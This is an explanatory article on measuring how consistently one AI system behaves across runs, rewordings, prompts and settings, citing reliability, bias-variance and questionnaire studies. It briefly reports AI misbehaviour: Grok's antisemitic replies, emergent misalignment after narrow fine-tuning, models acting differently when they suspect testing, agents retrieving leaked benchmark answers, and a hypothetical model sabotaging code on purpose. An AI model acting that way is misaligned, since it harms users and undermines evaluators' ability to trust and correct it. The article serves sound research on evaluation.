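# Individual machine behaviour: how consistently one AI system behaves across conditions and over time

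## What a within-machine study asks and how to design one

Machine behaviour is the study of AI systems by observation and experiment. A researcher gives a system inputs, records what it does and looks for regularities, much as a biologist studies an animal. One branch of the field studies how far a single system's behaviour stays the same when its circumstances change or time passes. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues outlined the field in *Machine behaviour* (2019), a review in *Nature*. They proposed studying intelligent machines as "a new class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology", whereas engineers had mostly studied them as products.

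The proposal addressed a practical problem. Engineers usually test whether a system does the job they built it for and report its score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. Outsiders often see only inputs and outputs, because companies keep the code and training data secret. Even people who can read the code may not be able to predict what the system will do. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he liked the word "behavior" because it emphasizes what an observer can see. Rahwan and colleagues caution that machines may behave in ways that differ in kind from anything in animals or people, so researchers can borrow biology's methods without assuming that its findings apply to machines.

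Studies of machine behaviour may look at individual machines, collectives of machines (trading programs in a market, for example), or mixed groups of machines and people. Studies of individual machines are either between-machine or within-machine. A between-machine study compares different systems under the same condition, as when a researcher feeds identical advertising inputs to several platforms. A within-machine study compares one system's behaviour under different conditions.

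Rahwan and colleagues pose three questions for within-machine studies: whether any of a system's behaviour stays constant across contexts, how its behaviour changes over time in the same or a different environment, and which environmental factors bring out a particular behaviour. Their review contains no measure of consistency and no threshold for calling a system consistent, so anyone who runs such a study has to supply both.

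### A parole score, a damaged robot and a virtual laboratory

In their review, Rahwan and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, for use in parole decisions. They ask, but don't answer, whether it would behave in unexpected ways on data that differ substantially from its training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. A study of this would hold the algorithm fixed, score people from a different region or decade, and measure how the scores and errors changed.

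The review cites *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which tested damage recovery in a six-legged walking robot driven by 18 motors. Before any damage, a simulation searched millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When the robot was damaged and slowed down, the program picked a promising gait from the map, tried it on the real robot, and corrected its speed predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait reached more than 90% of the best speed it predicted for any gait in the map.

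The team put the robot in six conditions. In each condition, they ran the procedure five times with each of eight independently generated maps, for a total of 240 runs, and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation, median (m/s) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
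| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds (range 24 to 134) and eight trials to recover. Whether it behaved "the same" after losing a leg depends on what one records. It kept between half and three quarters of its undamaged speed, but it moved its legs in a new way, since the gaits that still worked were largely those that had made least use of the missing leg. It is also debatable whether this counts as one machine, because eight maps on one body amount to eight controllers, and someone interested in the controller alone would have to analyse them separately.

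The third example, *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), applies psychological methods to algorithms. It describes a simulated psychology laboratory inside a 3D game world, where a software agent faces a virtual monitor and answers by looking at a target. The experimenters tested UNREAL, an advanced agent of the time that learned by trial and error from rewards. In one task, the agent had to report which way the gap in a letter C pointed as the experimenters varied the letter's size and contrast. The task became harder when the agent got at least 75% right and easier when it got fewer than half right. The method plots performance against one property of the stimulus, and a flat curve means the property makes no difference.

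UNREAL's performance depended on size and contrast in ways that human performance did not, and the agent learned faster about large targets than small ones. An average score would have hidden this. In response, Leibo and colleagues added a simple model of the fovea, the sharp centre of the human visual field, and the agent improved on both the laboratory tasks and ordinary game tasks. The results are harder to interpret because UNREAL could not follow verbal instructions and had to learn each task through rewards, so the agent was changing while the experimenters measured it.

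### Defining the system under study

To run a within-machine study of a present-day chatbot, a researcher must first decide what counts as one system. The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers fixed by training. A chatbot also has a system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the user's text, usually hidden from the user), settings, and the software that serves the answers. An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The system under study is the exact combination tested. The researcher can define it as the weights alone to study the effects of training, or as the whole service to study what users get. Anything the researcher plans to vary is a condition of the study and must be left out of the definition.

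Loose definitions cause errors. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. One was a line in the system prompt, meant to curb wordiness, that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April, when it also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Claude Code before and after that date and found it worse had good reason to blame the new model.

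Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the line. Engineers discovered its effect when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a procedure known as ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model was not the cause. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

The other two changes were a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers, and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. None of the three affected the API, which programmers use to call the models directly. Two researchers could therefore have tested "Claude" in the same week, one through the API and one through Claude Code, and reached opposite conclusions about whether it had declined, each correct for the system they tested.

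Hidden instructions can have much larger effects than a 3% drop in a score. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler a few days after Musk had advertised an improved version. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI, too, used ablations to identify the lines responsible, including one that told the chatbot to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and an outsider who cannot edit the hidden prompt cannot repeat the ablation.

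### Varying one condition and recording one behaviour

After defining the system, the researcher chooses one condition to vary and fixes the rest. The research question determines which condition to vary, such as the wording of a request, the tools available or the date of the test. Fixing the rest is harder than it looks with language models, because changing one detail in a prompt can also change what the model infers about others. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework paper in draft as of November 2026, gives an example from work by Gui and Toubia. When they told a model that a product's price was high, the model also inferred that competitors' prices were high, so the prompt changed more than the one price they meant to vary. A useful check is to ask the model, under each version of the prompt, what it assumes about the conditions that were meant to stay fixed.

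The researcher then chooses which behaviour to record, such as a final answer, a choice between options, a refusal, or the sequence of steps an agent takes. This choice has to be made before collecting the data. In the robot example, a researcher who chose between speed and leg movement afterwards could report stability or change at will.

### Sampling, temperature and the number of repeats

A within-machine study should hold constant how the system uses chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Temperature is a setting that changes how evenly the probability is spread across tokens before the draw. In the standard method, a temperature of *T* is equivalent to raising each probability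 to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that unlikely tokens almost never appear at low temperatures and appear more often at high ones, which makes the output more varied.

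Running each test once at a temperature of zero may not show how a system usually behaves. Anthropic's software documentation says that results are not fully deterministic even at zero. It also gives a default of 1, so a test at zero may describe a configuration that few users meet. Testers may also be unable to set the temperature. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the company does not let users change the sampling settings of its reasoning models.

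The researcher therefore has to repeat each test. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for the university's own users, advises running a script several times to get a representative sample, but the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher hopes to detect. If a system succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, the standard error is about 13 percentage points after ten attempts and 4 after a hundred. To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 77%, a researcher needs roughly 1,500 attempts under each condition just for the gap to equal twice its standard error. This alone makes small declines like Claude Code's easy to miss.

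The choice of what to repeat also matters, because repeating one task shows how much the system varies on that task, while adding tasks shows whether the result holds beyond the first. Measures of run-to-run consistency are based on the variation within a task. Cully and colleagues did five runs on each of eight maps, so they could in principle separate variation between runs on the same map from variation between maps.

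### Four difficulties of measurement

*AI Behavioral Science* describes four difficulties that within-machine studies face with current models, each of which changes what a researcher should report. The most familiar is that outputs are random. A single response is only one draw, so researchers should measure the distribution of responses. The paper proposes reporting at least the number of draws, the temperature and the whole distribution, whereas many studies would give only the most common answer.

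A model is sensitive to framing when its outputs change with the wording, order, language or format of a question. People are also sensitive to framing, but an experimenter can test only a few framings on human subjects and almost any number on a model. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore recommends reporting a sensitivity profile with every finding, which records how much the result changes across a set of paraphrases and formats. Which framings to include is still an open problem, and a narrow set will make any system look consistent.

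The Claude Code episode illustrates the difficulty of a hidden and changing instrument. A provider can alter or retire a model between two tests, which makes findings about commercial models "dated observations of a moving target". The proposed remedies are to disclose model identifiers, dates and full prompts, to rerun a fixed set of tests to detect silent updates, and to repeat the work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. An identifier alone would not have been enough in April 2026, because the system had changed even for Claude Code users who stayed on Opus 4.6 throughout.

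Finally, one system may hold several behavioural profiles. An operator can prompt a model into personas with different preferences and styles, so a regularity found under one prompt, such as a personality test result, may hold for only one persona. *AI Behavioral Science* also cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model further on a single narrow task and found that its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned, or at odds with what its developers intended. This is weaker evidence than the personas because the extra training altered the weights, so on a strict definition the experiment compares two systems. The paper also warns that models may act differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and that they may have seen the classic behavioural experiments in their training data.

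### Consistency, correctness and what users want

A system that gives the same wrong answer a hundred times is perfectly consistent, but it is correct less often than a less consistent system that gives the right answer 70 times out of a hundred. The robot experiment shows this difference between consistency and correctness on a physical machine. The hand-designed gait was consistent because it called for the same leg movements whatever the damage, but the robot's speed fell from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The adaptive program changed the robot's behaviour and kept it walking.

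*AI Behavioral Science* observes that adapting to context is desirable in some applications and not in others. A parole score should not depend on the day the file is scored, but it should change when the record of offences changes. A medical chatbot should explain a diagnosis differently to a child and to a doctor, but the diagnosis itself should stay the same. A researcher therefore has to write down, before collecting any data, which differences between conditions should change the system's behaviour and which should not. Otherwise, if the system changes its answer in 20% of cases, the researcher cannot tell whether it is faulty or working as intended.

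## Repeating and rewording the same task

In the simplest within-machine study, researchers give a system the same task several times without changing anything. The system's run-to-run consistency is how much the results agree. It also serves as a baseline for other comparisons. If a system often changes its answer when the question stays the same, a different answer to a reworded question is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

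### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should in theory produce identical text. However, computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that the number of other users' requests the server is handling at the same time and the way the chip schedules its work both vary from one request to the next. Either can change the order of the additions.

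The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Each later token depends on the text so far, so a single different word can alter the rest of an answer or an agent's next action.

An agent's surroundings can also vary between runs. A web page may change, and a simulated customer played by another language model may phrase a reply differently. Some of the variation between an agent's runs may therefore come from the test environment rather than the agent.

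### The outcome-consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently on the same task. They run each task several times and record the agent's success rate, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

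| Successes in five runs | Success rate *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

If *p* is the true success rate, two independent runs agree with probability (1 + score)/2, so a score of 0.36 means that they give the same result 68% of the time.

A system can score well on this measure by failing consistently. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a small model from March 2024 has an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best of the 15 agents.

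Part of this is arithmetic, because an agent with overall accuracy *a* cannot have an average score below (2*a* − 1)², however its successes are spread across tasks. The minimum is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy and 0 at 50%. The score therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of it, and researchers should report the two together. Another useful figure is the chance that every attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in five tries, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

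Five runs also make a system look steadier than it is. Suppose the true success rate on a task is 0.5, which should give a score of 0. Five runs can't split evenly, so the measured score is always higher. They are unanimous with a probability of 1/16 (score 1), split four to one with a probability of 5/16 (score 0.36), and split three to two with a probability of 10/16 (score 0.04), which gives an expected score of 0.2. In general, *n* runs turn a true score of *S* into an expected score of *S* + (1 − *S*)/*n*. An average of 0.60 over five runs therefore suggests a true value near 0.50, and scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

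The current scores are also not comparable with those in an earlier preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave a zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The figures below are from the corrected version.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also tested the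 agents with five paraphrases of each task, with simulated tool faults, and with changes to the format of the data and tools.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability, an average of scores for consistency, robustness and how well an agent judges its own success, rose only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. The contrast depends partly on the scale, because an agent that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. Between the lowest and highest scores, the error rate falls by about 76% and the gap to perfect reliability by about 58%, which is a smaller but not negligible improvement.

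The table shows the pattern in more detail for two OpenAI models released four months apart. It compares Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.754 | 0.815 |
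| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by 0.034. With only 26 tasks, a single task dropping from five successes to three would lower outcome consistency by more than that. According to the tracker, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so a score on one benchmark is a poor guide to the score on the other.

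The group also compared the steps that agents took. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. If an agent searches, reads and calculates in one run, and reads, searches and calculates in the next, its action types match perfectly, but its action order scores 0.33. All 15 agents scored higher on types (0.77 to 0.90) than on order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions but vary in when they take them. Some of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because runs with the same sequence must contain the same actions, but runs with the same actions can order them differently.

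Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation for the consistency of outcomes is that weaker models fail repeatedly at the same tasks, which raises their scores because the minimum consistency score is high when accuracy is low. Comparing models only on tasks that both sometimes solve would help to separate these explanations.

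All of these outcome scores are based only on whether each run passed or failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning is still a failure, and that an agent which stops to ask for human help when its information is incomplete has behaved reliably. An agent could do either of these in five runs out of five, and a reader could not tell from its outcome consistency.

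### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Robustness to rewording is an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept writing in this style for the rest of the conversation. Robustness to faults is the agent's accuracy when its tools have simulated timeouts, server errors and similar problems, divided by its accuracy without them, also capped at 1.

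Agents handled faults better than rewording. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or higher for robustness to faults, but only two scored that high for robustness to rewording, and the lowest rewording score was 0.66. Rewording affected agents less on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of a question can start a different web search and compound the error.

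The fault test was less severe than the paraphrasing test, however. Every paraphrased task had new wording, but faults affected only 20% of tool calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the software ran as described, only about 2% of calls produced a fault that reached the agent, and an agent making 20 calls per task would see no faults in about two thirds of its tasks. The high scores therefore show that agents can tolerate rare faults, but are little evidence of how they handle a tool that stays broken.

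Paraphrases also may not be equivalent to the original task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other paraphrases may lose information and make a task harder. Researchers should therefore have people check that each version asks for the same thing.

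Total accuracy also hides some changes. If an agent fails ten tasks it had passed before rewording, and passes ten it had failed, it still scores a perfect 1. To tell whether rewording changed its behaviour, a researcher has to compare results task by task, and check the number of changes against the number that occur when the wording stays fixed.

### Limits of the study and the objection from capability

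Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents perform, and that they used only one scaffold for each. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher temperature. They could not do this for the reasoning models, which ran at their default settings, so the study does not cleanly separate the effects of reasoning and sampling.

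The final version also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including through a file that contained them and online copies of the benchmark. Such leaks matter for consistency because an agent that looks up an answer can repeat it perfectly. The newest models in the study were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in April or May 2026, so the results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

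Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. When accuracy is imperfect, one model may fail on the same tasks every time, which its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

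The tracker's scores partly support both sides. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. But two agents with nearly the same average accuracy (50.3% and 49.9%) have different outcome consistencies (0.55 and 0.67). The reply is convincing at today's levels of accuracy, but the objection will be stronger on any benchmark that models come close to solving.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

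Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied only the errors and asked how much of a model's error comes from variation between attempts and how much from a repeated mistake. Their method splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance, while one that picks different options on different attempts has variance. Statisticians traditionally estimate bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled a fixed model at least 30 times per question, changing the random seed each time and, on two benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

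A system can have a low error but a high error-incoherence. Suppose one system has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 25%. Another has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The second system has less error and less variance, but it scores as more incoherent because it makes far fewer repeated mistakes.

On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence can rise as a model improves. For coding, Hägele and colleagues used the squared difference between a program's test results and a perfect set of passes. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 50% therefore becomes five times as incoherent by this measure.

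The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the team split the answers to each science question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was similar in both halves. The team found the same result on programming tasks when it split the attempts by number of actions.

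This is better evidence because the question stays fixed, but it still doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the team instructed models to reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Because that experiment changed reasoning length directly, it suggests that longer reasoning does not in itself cause incoherence.

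Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. Averaging several o4-mini answers made variance fall in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because it would have to undo each one before making the next.

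### The dispute over misalignment

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of capable future AI systems on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In a blog summary, they describe failures as increasingly "dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment".

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity shift between a technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary English meaning. RobertM also argues that the experiments could not support conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results. The wording of *The Hot Mess of AI* has since become more precise, changing from "incoherence" in the conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the current version.

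The arithmetic supports the objection about definitions, because error-incoherence measures whether errors repeat, not why they happen. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one program in a hundred, at random, and writes the rest correctly. Its error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test would be 99%, even though every failure served a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question would score 0%, and it may have no goal at all.

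*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length, does not establish the conclusion. The median split partly answers this criticism because it compares attempts at the same question. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

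Hägele and colleagues believe that in their tasks the training objective matched what the developers wanted, so the experiments barely tested what happens when it doesn't. They expect that where developers specify the objective badly, its flaws would dominate the error as models become more capable, because variance and the model's own departures from the objective would both shrink, and that the resulting failures would therefore be consistent.

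## Looking for traits that hold across contexts

Rahwan and colleagues' first question for within-machine studies was whether any of a system's behaviour stays constant across contexts. Researchers cannot answer it by repeating or rewording a task, because the task stays the same. Someone who calls a system cautious or honest is describing how it behaves in situations that may otherwise have little in common, such as investing money and treating patients. Psychologists call a tendency that holds across such situations a trait. They often measure traits in people with questionnaires, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models.

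### How a questionnaire can mislead

Respondents to a personality questionnaire rate how well each statement describes them, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. In a test of neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, so psychologists call the item forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so that item is reverse-keyed. If a respondent answers 4 to both, the answers conflict and suggest response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question.

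Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the two kinds of item to separate bias from trait. They model each answer as

answer = *m* + *k*(*t* − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *t* is the respondent's trait and *b* is the bias. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the forward answers average *t* + *b* and the reverse answers average 2*m* − *t* + *b*. Solving for the two unknowns gives

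*t* = *m* + (forward mean − reverse mean)/2

*b* = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint, a model that averages 4 on both forward and reverse items has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. A model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both models a 4. Adding a few reverse items corrects this only partly. Testers flip the reverse answers before averaging, so a 4 becomes a 2. With 80% forward items, the first model would still score 3.6, and it would score 3 only if the items were evenly split.

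### Bias between models and within one model

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They put each item in a new chat at a temperature of zero and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. They also used 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk, for a total of 29 instruments.

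Respondents' forward and reverse means should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in a trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. The correlation was negative for all five traits among people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive for all five among models (+0.61 to +0.81). Under the statistical model above, bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation between respondents, where *r* is this correlation, or 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' range only to about 78–87%.

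The 81–90% range describes how much bias contributes to differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers it produces. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, agreeableness would explain none of the differences between them and bias would explain them all, even if each model's agreeableness were steady. However, the models' trait estimates clustered near the neutral midpoint, so there is little sign that they all share a strong trait.

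To test whether each model was consistent with itself, Meyer and colleagues took the 14 instruments with reverse-keyed items and computed two profiles per model, one from the forward items and one from the reverse items. The two profiles should be nearly the same if a model answers according to its traits, but they differed, more so for risk than for personality. On the study's index of average bias, the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. Even the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 shifted substantially. A tester could therefore make the same model look more or less risk-seeking by choosing different items.

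The average person scored 0.09 on this index, but averaging understates how biased individuals are, because leanings in opposite directions cancel out. The proprietary models compared better with individual people. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

The usual check of a questionnaire misses the problem. Psychologists test whether its items agree with one another, often using Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.7 is a conventional minimum. The models reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse items, but alpha turned negative on balanced instruments. Choice tasks had the same weakness. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick the letter B appears risk-seeking.

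Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one questionnaire. A within-machine study could therefore find a real consistency in how the model fills in the form and mistake it for a trait.

None of this proves that models lack traits, since items such as "I like to go to parties" may be poor questions for software. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening internal features linked to particular traits changed how the model expressed those traits in a varied set of new situations. This suggests that models contain something trait-like that an experimenter can adjust, but it does not show that an unaltered model keeps it at a constant level.

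### What models report and what they do

A questionnaire would still be useful if its results predicted behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models and four tasks:

- Risk-taking: the model plays a card game and decides how many cards to turn over, each of which may bring a reward or a penalty.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
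- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, states its confidence and then reviews it. The test measures whether confidence matches accuracy, which is much narrower than telling the truth.
- Implicit bias: the model sorts words in a text version of a psychological test for stereotyped associations.

The team compared Big Five questions with questions about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. Each behaviour-specific questionnaire had two versions that presented different policies, for example judging independently or deferring when uncertain. The team ran each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether its behaviour changed along with its self-reports. In one arm, the model completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, while in the other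 it began the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers.

The table gives the correlations between self-report and behaviour in each arm. The last two columns show how well the self-reports and the behaviour in one arm matched those in the other.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-reports across arms | Behaviour across arms |
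|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers no longer predicted their behaviour when the questionnaire and the behavioural test were not in the same conversation. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so a questionnaire in the same conversation acted as a mild instruction and helped produce the behaviour it seemed to predict.

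The conversation hardly affected the models' implicit bias. Their associations were nearly identical in both arms, which the team attributes to training, so the link between those associations and the models' self-reports held. But the link is inverse: when a model reported a stronger intention to sort without bias, its associations tended to be more stereotyped. Taking the stated intention at face value would have been misleading in both arms.

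Honesty falls between these cases, since the behaviour was partly stable and most of the link remained. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire were not exact opposites.

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in a shared conversation. On the risk, sycophancy and honesty tasks, the best correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. With the specific questions, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the link fell from +0.72 in a shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link for any model that had lost it.

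These correlations measure whether self-report and behaviour vary together, not whether a behaviour is constant. A model that was equally cautious under every setting would produce no correlation, because correlation requires variation. To find constants, researchers therefore have to examine the behaviour itself.

### Caution in three settings

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for attitudes to risk that hold across contexts. They tested six models and 100 people on flying a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money among three assets. Each model completed 100 trials per task.

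In every trial, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the team placed the model's decision in one of five categories from cautious to aggressive. They estimated the typical decision at each level of perceived danger and averaged these estimates across all levels. This distinguishes a model that fails to notice danger from one that notices it and goes ahead. The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

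| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Patients | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |
| Investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

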